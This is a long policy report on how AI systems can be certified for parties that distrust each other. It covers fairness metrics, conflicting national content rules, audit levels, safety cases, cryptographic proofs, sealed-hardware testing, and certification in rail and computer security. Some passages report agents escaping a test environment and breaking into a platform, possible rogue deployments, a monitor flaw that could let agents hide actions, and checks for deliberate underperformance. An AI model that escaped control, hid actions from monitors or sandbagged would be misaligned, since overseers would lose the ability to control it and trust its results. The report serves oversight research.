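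Redesigning the score removes one disparity but creates another. If the designers cut the first group's false positive rate to 20% and still catch 70% of its reoffenders, a high-risk rating is right 78% of the time in that group and 60% in the other, so the score fails Northpointe's test. If they instead keep the PPV at 60% in both groups and cut the first group's false positive rate to 20%, the score misses 70% of that group's reoffenders.

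In Broward County, the recorded base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. ProPublica counted scores above 4 as high risk, and some critics preferred a cutoff of 7, but Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates between the two groups at both cutoffs.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, with no cutoff at all. They asked for calibration, which means that of the people who get a score of 0.6, 60% reoffend, whichever group they belong to. They also asked that people who do not reoffend get the same average score, x, in both groups, and that people who do reoffend get the same average score, y. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of reoffenders, so for a group with base rate p,

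(1 − p)x + py = p

Two groups with different base rates give two lines that cross only at the point x = 0, y = 1, where everyone who will not reoffend scores 0 and everyone who will scores 1. The three requirements are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

The two tests conflict more when the groups' base rates are further apart. With the PPV and FNR from the example, base rates of 51% and 39% produce false positive rates of about 49% and 30%. With base rates of 41% and 39%, the false positive rates differ by less than three percentage points, so a certificate that allowed a five-point difference could satisfy both sides. The base rates are themselves open to dispute because they count only the reoffending that the authorities learned of.

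The conflict also depends on the consequences of a high rating. If judges add 12 months to the sentences of people rated high risk, people who would never have reoffended serve on average 3.2 months longer in the first group than in the second. Chouldechova limits this analysis to cases where a high rating brings a penalty. Some American probation services use a risk score to decide who gets more help, so a false positive may benefit the person.

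### Rules about what a model may say

Chinese and US rules for language models come close to requiring opposite answers, although no theorem rules out satisfying both. China's national standard for generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks. The first eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values" and include inciting people to subvert state power, undermining national unity and harming the national image. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. At least 90% of its sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

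The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history and image, among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by making the model silent about China. The model has to discuss the country without harming its image.

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users ask for facts and that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The guidance that followed, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), told agencies they could ask suppliers about any changes made to comply with another government's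 regulations.

*Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that when CBS News asked Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, whether China has forced labour camps for Uyghurs, it answered that there were none, only "vocational skills education and training centers". Human rights organisations, governments and international bodies have found otherwise, so the answer fails the American test of truthfulness. A Chinese examiner would probably judge that an answer describing their findings harms the national image.

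Refusing to answer questions on forbidden topics helps a model pass assessment in China and might comply with the wording of the American order, but American evaluators would still object. The order requires truthful responses but does not clearly require a response to every question. It also lets suppliers meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions to the model, so a developer might comply by publishing its list of forbidden topics. However, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary of tests on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists censorship as a possible risk to consumers and national security.

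Chinese models follow Chinese rules less closely than the standard would suggest. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models and found that some Chinese models criticised the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, for example, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". Behaviour also varies with language. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

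Ozerov scores answers from −1, least pro-China, to +1, most pro-China. A Chinese regulator and an American buyer could in principle use the same scores but want them at opposite ends of the scale, so they would not agree on a pass mark. They might not agree on the scores either, because Ozerov judges favourable descriptions of the Chinese government from a Western liberal-democratic perspective.

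### Military and civilian safety

Khlaaf and Myers West use "safety" as engineers do, to mean protecting things that may include military assets as well as lives and the environment. Weapons testers must also establish that a weapon is fit for its purpose, which includes destroying the intended enemy within the laws of war. AI companies often use "safety" to mean keeping a model aligned with human intentions and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. If a model declines to help choose a target, its maker may count that as safe behaviour while an army counts it as a failure.

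Khlaaf and Myers West argue that military and civilian engineers share a tradition of setting numerical limits and testing a system for a particular use, and that AI companies have departed from it. Soldiers and civilians both want a targeting system to be reliable and to spare bystanders. Certifiers could meet those demands by testing to the stricter limit, but no certificate can satisfy both an army and someone who objects to the targeting itself.

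The two sides may also add up harm differently. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power, distinguished the risk to each individual from the risk of many people dying at once. He thought that military organisations put too much weight on the second. An air-defence system that fires sooner might lower the chance of losing a city but raise the danger to nearby crews. The two measures would then rank the old and new systems in opposite orders.

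In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". After a dispute, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a note by the law firm Burr. That March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, proposed similar terms for civilian contracts. Its draft would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", as Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported. Another term, described in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, would have stopped an AI system from refusing work because of its supplier's policies. Under that term, a refusal required by a safety certificate could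 have breached the contract. GSA dropped both terms in June.

### What remains possible

Certifiers can give each side its own certificate. For COMPAS, one certificate could truthfully state that a high-risk rating means the same for both groups, and another that the error rates differ. But someone has to pay for two examinations, and the supplier will advertise the one it passes. The defendant doesn't choose which one the judge reads. The American government already separates military systems in this way, since Vought's guidance leaves national security systems to other policies. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that company secrecy and military classification together hide such systems from independent scrutiny. They add that military standards can set precedents for civilian ones, so a lax military certificate could lower civilian standards too.

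A developer can instead build different versions for different places. Hirundo, an Israeli company, says it can remove Qwen's political bias and plans to publish a "Westernized" version. Removing a website filter is not enough, because DeepSeek's models remain censored when people run them on their own computers, according to Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls* (2026). Each altered version is a new system whose other behaviour needs testing again. CBS reported that when the consultancy Booz Allen asked Qwen for computer code and told it the project was for the US government, the code contained 130% more security vulnerabilities. Correcting what a model says about Xinjiang would not necessarily remove those vulnerabilities.

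Regional versions also work only when the populations are separate. Black and white defendants in Broward County face the same courts, so the two sides of the COMPAS dispute can't each have their own version. And people can copy a downloadable model into a country whose government doesn't want that version.

Parties can also limit a certificate to what they agree on. Of the 31 risks in the Chinese standard, nine concern discrimination, and seven concern harms to individuals such as defamation and invasion of privacy. An American buyer might want tests for nearly all of these. Northpointe and ProPublica could both have accepted a document that gave the four quantities for each group without a verdict. But such a certificate leaves out whatever the parties care enough about to fight over, and a hurried reader may mistake the omission for approval. Agreement on a heading can also hide a contradiction.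 The American order condemns "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", while some critics of biased AI would call the same adjustment a remedy for discrimination.

The last possibility is that someone with the authority to choose between the definitions does so. Evidence can inform this choice but can't settle it. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone, and a legislature could use that range to defend quite different cutoffs. Starr thought that in a democracy the technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk.

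GSA's contract clause resulted from such a political choice. The March draft banned AI components from foreign developers, and industry objected, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The June draft removed the ban. In the final version, in force since October 19, GSA asks suppliers to favour American systems and to disclose whether they have configured a model to meet a foreign government's requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

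The prohibition on partisan or ideological judgments is also gone. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reported that suppliers now need only use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective. That standard is easier to accept, partly because it leaves more undecided. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and for other factors it chooses, so a supplier can sign the contract without knowing which tests its model will have to pass. The standard may also be temporary, because GSA can rescind the clause, which departs from its ordinary regulations, and Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

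## What makes evidence convincing to someone who distrusts its supplier?

Even after the parties agree on a test, they still have to believe its result. The developer usually holds most of the evidence about an AI system and gains from a good verdict. It also has legitimate reasons to keep much of that evidence secret, since a rival could copy a model from its weights and a criminal could use a detailed description of the safeguards to get around them. Outside testers need to keep their questions secret too. If they send the questions to the developer's servers, the developer could train its next model on them, and a good score from that model would mean little.

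Outside investigators may get to see very little. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They agreed on seven questions with the company beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen during training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Someone who suspects that OpenAI's training caused the behaviour would most want that question answered.

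### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits by how much the auditor had to take on trust. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a few weeks of testing to continuous checks that should hold up against a company determined to cheat. Its cost figures are loose estimates, and its readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026 that assumed early investment. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

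| Level | Time and access | Should catch | Could miss | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to elicit; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
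| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
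| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The auditors' methods change with their access. At AAL-1 they run their own private tests and read what the company gives them. At AAL-2 they repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, look for signs that the model performs badly on purpose, and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. At AAL-3 they watch training runs and releases as they happen. At AAL-4 they would take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

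The first two levels mostly catch mistakes, while the upper two should also catch lies. Brundage and colleagues concede that when the stakes are very high, even AAL-3 would not be enough for someone who expects the company to exploit any opening. That person would need AAL-4, which the researchers considered infeasible when they wrote.

An audit can also mislead even when its findings are accurate. Auditors might examine a company's well-controlled public product but not a riskier model that only its staff use. Or the findings might become outdated, for example if the hospital's supplier relaxed a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, and want conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding.

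A company can hide problems from an audit by refusing access. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a rating scheme that removes this advantage. The lowest of its four ratings is for inadequate access, one step below the rating for a system that assessors examined and found deficient. If they can't assess one stage of a system's development, the whole system gets the lowest rating. A supplier therefore does worse by hiding a weakness than by showing it, but a supplier protecting a real secret gets the same low rating. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse conclusions only when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This is fairer, but the two sides could then dispute whether a justification is adequate.

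### What auditors have managed since

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot covering one month that the evaluation organisation ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company provided its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

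METR's assessment resembled AAL-2 in breadth, because it covered how whole companies used AI, but it was closer to AAL-1 in how brief it was and how much it relied on what the companies told METR. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw without public notice, so a distrustful reader cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators in a similarly unequal relationship, even leaving aside who pays them.

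That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent a researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to attack the system that monitors its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers could see code and documents and talk to some technical staff, using OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a summary. The company could redact sensitive information, which the researchers could not then reveal independently. They saw more of OpenAI than METR had in the spring but had less freedom to disclose it.

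Dario Amodei's proposal for evaluators who work inside the laboratories tries to provide both. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that a company that reserves the right to hold things back has already failed on safety. He also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. Yet auditors who share an office and socialise with the staff may find it hard to criticise them.

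Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of the audited model each one could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, and more queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside the model. In another, the auditor had to detect when a developer reported the model's answer to a different input from the one submitted, and seeing the model's internal layers was decisive. When the auditor tried to detect lies by four language models, seeing one internal layer gave most of the benefit, and seeing more did not always help with new kinds of lies.

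A party that doubts only whether a product treats people equally might accept more queries instead of access to its internals. A party that suspects the developer of faking answers should insist on that access. The exact trade-offs probably don't carry over to commercial systems, because the classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny.

### Arguments a critic can take apart

A safety case can show a distrustful party which part of the auditors' reasoning to doubt, while an assurance level indicates only how thoroughly the auditors looked. Adler and Klaes (2022) describe the structure of a safety case in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, using the more general term "assurance case". It starts with a main claim, such as that the hospital's assistant is acceptably safe for prescribing there. Reasoning steps connect this claim to narrower ones,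 evidence supports the narrowest, and each step comes with its assumptions.

The national regulator's grounds for accepting the assistant fit this form. One narrower claim states how often the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, and another states what share of those doses the pharmacist misses. The reasoning step multiplies the two rates, assuming the pharmacist catches the assistant's mistakes as reliably as anyone else's.

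A critic who doubts that assumption can reject the one step and keep the rest. If she thinks the pharmacist would catch only 90 of every 100 mistakes by the assistant, not 99, then up to 1 patient in 10,000 would receive a dangerous dose. That rate still satisfies the research team and the safety board but not the national regulator. The supplier can then test that step directly by mixing 300 dangerous recommendations into a set of practice prescriptions. If the pharmacist caught them all, the miss rate would probably be below 1%. This test would take much less work than 300,000 more trials. But the assistant made no dangerous recommendations in its 3,000 cases, so the testers would have to invent some, and the critic could fairly ask whether they resembled the mistakes the assistant makes.

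Adler and Klaes, at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, recommend safety cases because the usual method of certifying machinery fits AI badly. In that method, engineers work out how reliable a safety function must be and look up the measures to apply in a table. An auditor can check every measure, but the standard's writers did not write down their argument that those measures make the machine safe. That argument may hold for an emergency stop but fail for a robot that decides how to steer around people.

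Safety cases also let suppliers pass evidence along. A company might sell a factory a component that detects workers with an infrared camera, and claim that it works as long as body heat shows through their clothes. The factory can use this claim in its own safety case, provided it restricts what the workers wear. After installation, it can also measure how often body heat fails to show through. Carmakers already rely heavily on safety cases, which are also well known in the nuclear, railway and medical industries.

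Adler and Klaes took their proposal to a workshop in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, where industry experts, accident insurers and members of standards committees discussed it. Ideally, any two auditors would reach the same verdict on the same safety case. The framework from Zenzic, a British body that promotes self-driving vehicles, gives auditors a common procedure for assessing a case, but Adler and Klaes found that it doesn't specify when they should accept one. Two auditors could follow every step, read the same evidence about the pharmacist and come to opposite conclusions. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, but Adler and Klaes cite a review that found no plausible justification for relying on any of them when deciding which critical systems to deploy.

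The workshop also ran into the problem of secrecy. If a supplier shows the claims for its component but hides the reasoning behind them, outsiders can't look for counterarguments, and a distrustful party has to take the supplier's word for the reasoning. Even when the reasoning is open, few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to review it. A checklist can be faster and cheaper because it takes less reasoning.

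### Proofs that the recipient checks

For some properties, a recipient doesn't need the auditor's judgment. In 1996 the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee described proof-carrying code, a way to safely run a program from an untrusted supplier. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the program the conditions it must meet to comply, and checks that the proof establishes them.

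Suppose the program filters network traffic, and the policy allows it to read only the 60 bytes of each packet. If it reads the byte at position i inside a loop, 0 ≤ i < 60 must hold at every read. The supplier's proof could show that i starts at 0, that it goes up by one on each pass, and that the loop ends when i reaches 60. If someone changed the loop to end at 61, the old proof would no longer fit and the check would fail. Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one took only 1 to 3 milliseconds for Necula and Lee's packet filters.

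The recipient has to trust only the checker, the computer and her own policy, so she doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether they are honest. The policy is P in the acceptance condition, and each recipient can choose and publish her own. But it has to be a precise statement about what the program does. "Reads only these bytes" qualifies, while "never gives a patient a dangerous dose" doesn't, because it also depends on the patients.

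*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to the effects of AI systems on the world. The proposal requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. Its result could be a full proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm or, more weakly, an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier does more computing.

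The hospital's specification might be that no more than 1 prescription in 100,000 leads to a dangerous dose. The world model would have to cover how drugs act on patients with different weights and illnesses, how often nurses mistype an allergy, and how carefully a pharmacist reads at the end of a shift. It would need to include every possible effect relevant to the specification and use cautious estimates where nobody knew the exact figure.

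Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably has a low failure rate, but that may change if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. They also credit better engineering theory with making bridges safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while fewer than 0.4% per decade fail now.

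The example of the aggressive drivers also counts against a proof if its world model assumes that drivers won't change. But in a proof that assumption is written down, so a critic can find it and ask for a more cautious one. The bridge comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because engineers had mechanics to work with and nobody has a comparably good theory of how people respond to a talking machine. Proof-carrying code avoided this difficulty because its "world" was a processor whose behaviour the manufacturer had documented.

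Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are difficult to formalise, and suggest using several specifications at once. They think the limit on risk should ideally come from collective deliberation. Parties who can't agree on one could each write their own and ask for a proof that the system meets it, as the recipients of proof-carrying code can. Each party would still have to believe the world model or supply its own.

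### Proving a score without showing the model

The recipient of proof-carrying code can see the program, but an AI developer wants to keep its weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove a test result, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short number computed from the weights that binds the developer to them without disclosing them. Testers then publish their questions. The developer returns the model's answers with a proof that the committed weights produced them, and anyone can check the proof and grade the answers. In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues demonstrated this on a range of real models, certifying accuracy and fairness scores.

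These proofs commonly turn the model's computation into an equation between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the checker compares them at a point picked at random from q possible values, a false equation passes with probability at most d/q. If d is one million and q is 2⁶⁴, that probability is about 1 in 18 trillion. The developer mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the checker can't learn anything about the weights from the values it reveals.

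If the testers publish their questions before the developer commits to a model's weights, the developer can train a model to answer them and commit to that one. The proof also covers only the committed weights, and customers may be using another version. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that proving which version of a model is running looks technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

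The main obstacle is computing time. zkLLM, a system Haochen Sun and colleagues published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the hospital's 3,000 answers one after another would take about a month, and the leading models are much larger.

### Tests inside sealed hardware

Secure hardware is much faster, but the parties have to trust its makers. It runs software in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware also signs a fingerprint of that software, and outsiders can use this signed fingerprint, called an attestation, to confirm which program is running. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that runs safety tests in an enclave for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. Users can then verify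 that the model they are talking to passed the tests.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a commercial company's own model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a developer that sees test questions in advance to a student who sees the exam early. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, with unused questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions. Neither tester could see the model's weights. OpenMined, which makes the PySyft software that coordinated the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the questions or the answers.

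The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), sets out the procedure:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its questions and grading code.
2. One of them rents the enclave, which gives it no special power except to switch the machine off.
3. The enclave produces its signed fingerprint, so that both sides can check the software.
4. Each side uploads its material, reviews the code and approves it.

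The test runs only after both sides have approved the code. The code contains trade secrets too, but according to MINT Research, each side can black out the secret parts. Software then limits those parts to calling functions on an approved list, none of which can reach the network. An evaluator can therefore approve code she can't read, knowing that it has no way to send her questions out.

The computing overhead is under 5%, according to earlier measurements of the Nvidia chip involved. Most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review, which the same parties could presumably reuse in a second test. OpenMined had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI institute, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public dataset. The 2026 pilot protected real secrets on both sides, though the model was small enough to fit on one chip. The team's next target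 is a cluster of machines.

Someone who distrusts Google would still find gaps. Rebuilding the model entirely from inspectable code proved too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted some Google code that no outsider had inspected. Google's own services also sign and check the attestation. The people running the pilot published the method but no score, and AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence. A rival government would have further reasons for doubt, including who made the chips.

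### Who picks the test?

Even if a supplier can prove its test results, someone has to choose the tests. A supplier could prove that its hospital assistant recommended no dangerous doses in 3,000 cases, but if all the patients were healthy adults, a children's hospital would learn almost nothing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to ensure that results are informative about settings other than those tested. A supplier could also run fifty tests and publish proofs only for the ones that went well. Each proof would be valid, but none would reveal the missing results, so a distrustful party should ask for the list of tests before anyone runs them.

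Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has picked. But auditors also disagree, and Krywko reports that there is no standard for a rigorous audit.

Sealed hardware makes it safer for a supplier to let in several testers with different concerns. AVERI used MLCommons questions from a general set about hazards, while Singapore's institute wrote its own to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. A patients' group worried about leaked medical records could bring a test for that, and the supplier would never see the questions. The supplier would have to agree to the test first, though, and could refuse.

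The testers must then judge the answers. If AVERI and the Singapore institute had disagreed about whether an answer was harmful, the hardware could have confirmed only that the model gave that answer.

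## How do other industries get one certificate accepted under different national rules?

In older industries, regulators in different countries have disagreed for decades. A firewall, a railway signal, a pacemaker or an airliner may have to satisfy the laws of a dozen countries, and repeating every examination in each would be expensive and reveal little. Governments have therefore found ways to rely on each other's examinations while keeping their own laws.

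### Computer security: buyers write the requirements

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products such as firewalls, smart cards and databases. According to an early introduction from the Common Criteria project, the standard merged separate European, American and Canadian criteria and made it possible for evaluation results to be recognized worldwide.

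A government that needs firewalls first writes a Protection Profile, which lists the threats a firewall must resist, the functions it needs and the buyers' assumptions about its surroundings, such as that it will be kept in a locked room. A manufacturer then states what its product does. A licensed laboratory checks that statement, and a national agency reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In terms of the acceptance condition, a profile puts P and some of the assumptions in Aᵢ into one document, so a buyer whose server room has no lock can see that the certificate doesn't cover her.

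Many certificates also carry an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. At EAL1 the laboratory mostly tests the product's functions, at EAL4 it also studies the design and source code, and EAL7 requires formal mathematical methods. The level measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, so a product certified at EAL2 may be more secure than one certified at EAL4.

Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept each other's certificates. The arrangement had 36 member countries in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* page. About half of them run schemes that issue certificates, and the others only accept them. These schemes have issued many certificates, and sec-certs' *Common Criteria* database has nearly 7,000 records.

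Countries used to recognise each other's certificates up to EAL4, according to atsec (2012), a company that evaluates products for certification. But two laboratories could examine similar products with different rigour and both report EAL4. Atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) infers that some countries had stopped trusting others' certificates at levels they had previously accepted.

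In September 2012 the Common Criteria members met in Paris and agreed on a new basis for recognizing each other's certificates. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* describes the plan. Governments, manufacturers and laboratories would together write "collaborative" profiles, each for one type of product and with its own test activities, and recognition would rest on the "achievable common level" of these profiles. Two nations opposed limiting recognition of all other certificates to EAL2, but the revised arrangement of 2014 included that limit.

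Common Criteria members recognise one another's certificates up to EAL4 if the product meets a collaborative profile, and otherwise only up to EAL2. The *Certified Products* page lists the Fort Fox data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, which the Dutch scheme certified at EAL7 in 2023. The listing shows no collaborative profile, so other members recognise the certificate only up to EAL2. A foreign buyer can still read the Dutch report and accept all of its findings, but her government has not agreed to accept those above EAL2.

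Narrowing recognition did not immediately solve the underlying problem. In August 2013, atsec (2013) found that none of the 119 profiles on the official website was collaborative. The company blamed the arrangement for never specifying how competent laboratories and national schemes had to be, or how anyone would oversee them. Because atsec sells evaluations, it has an interest in deep ones, but its diagnosis fits the fact that members still could not compare their results after sharing a standard and a written method for years.

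Collaborative profiles eventually appeared for network devices, disk encryption, databases and biometric scanners, among others. They take time to write. The group working on printers and copiers released its first draft in September 2021 and the finished profile in October 2022.

China and Russia remain outside the arrangement, although China publishes the criteria as a national standard. The latest version of the first part, *GB/T 18336.1-2024* (Code of China, 2024), took effect in November 2024. CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* warns that Chinese product reviews may require foreign companies to hand over source code, and that regulators can treat local suppliers as more secure because they are more "controllable". A state that counts the supplier's nationality as part of security has little reason to accept another state's certificate, even when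 both use the same criteria.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts those from other members. It stopped because it thought evaluations of single products were becoming less relevant to cybersecurity as a whole and few British developers or buyers wanted them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends certified products on its *Common Criteria* page, but also tells buyers there that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. The page also carries bulletins on newly found flaws, including three in Citrix's NetScaler networking products in October 2026.

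### Rail: three ways to decide how much risk is tolerable

Firewall buyers mostly disagreed about how far to trust a laboratory. European railways faced a harder problem because their countries disagreed about how much risk was tolerable.

British engineers reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. French engineers require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces (GAME, *globalement au moins équivalent*). A German approach starts from minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), the death rate from natural causes in the age group where it is lowest. For children of about 5 to 15, that rate is roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. If a person uses up to 20 technical systems, and together they may add no more than this rate, each may add 1 in 100,000 a year.

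Suppose a railway's new signals would raise a regular passenger's risk of dying in a signalling accident from 2 in a million a year to 3 in a million. The signals would easily pass the German test but fail the French one. Whether they pass the British test depends on what else the railway could do. Say an extra device would cut the risk to 1 in a million for 100,000 regular passengers, preventing 0.2 deaths a year, or six over 30 years. If the country values preventing a death at £2 million, the device is worth £12 million. The railway would have to buy it at £5 million but not at £500 million.

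With the device fitted, all three countries would accept the signals. The traditions can therefore agree on a system even though they would have argued about it for different reasons. The argument is as much about money as about safety. The traditions can also be combined, as in a Swiss method for signalling. Global Railway Review describes how it first checks each person's risk against limits derived from MEM, then applies ALARP based on how much society is willing to pay to prevent a death.

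Countries did not have to choose one of the three traditions of risk acceptance. EN 50126, the European standard for railway safety and reliability, covers how to apply risk acceptance principles and criteria in its second part (SIST, 2018), and its guidance describes all three traditions. The EU's common safety method, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (European Commission, 2013), then harmonised the steps around them: how companies manage risk, what safety information they exchange and what evidence they produce. The regulation defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", nearly word for word the definition Habli gives for AI.

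The method works roughly as follows:

1. The railway or manufacturer proposing a change decides whether it is significant, considering the worst credible consequence of a failure, how new and complex the change is, whether they can monitor and reverse it, and what smaller changes came before.
2. If the change is significant, they list the hazards.
3. They show that each risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with one already proven in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. Under an amendment by the European Commission (2015), they must estimate explicitly wherever the other two routes do not cover a hazard.
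4. An independent assessment body examines how they applied the process and what came out of it, and writes a report.

The comparison route is close to the French tradition, while British and German engineers can use ALARP and MEM, respectively, when they estimate risk explicitly. The European Railway Agency's *Guide for the application of the CSM Regulation* (Jovicic, 2009) told companies that they could keep using their existing methods to comply.

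On some points the countries did agree on numbers. If a failure of a technical system could directly cause an accident with many deaths, designers need not reduce the risk further once they show that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours. If it could kill only a very few people, the limit is once in ten million hours. At the first limit, a fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would average one such failure in 200 years. Countries could agree on limits for a piece of equipment more easily than on how safe each part of a railway should be. In a 2009 decision (available on EUR-Lex), the European Commission found that common targets were feasible only for the railway as a whole, partly because the data on its parts were so poor.

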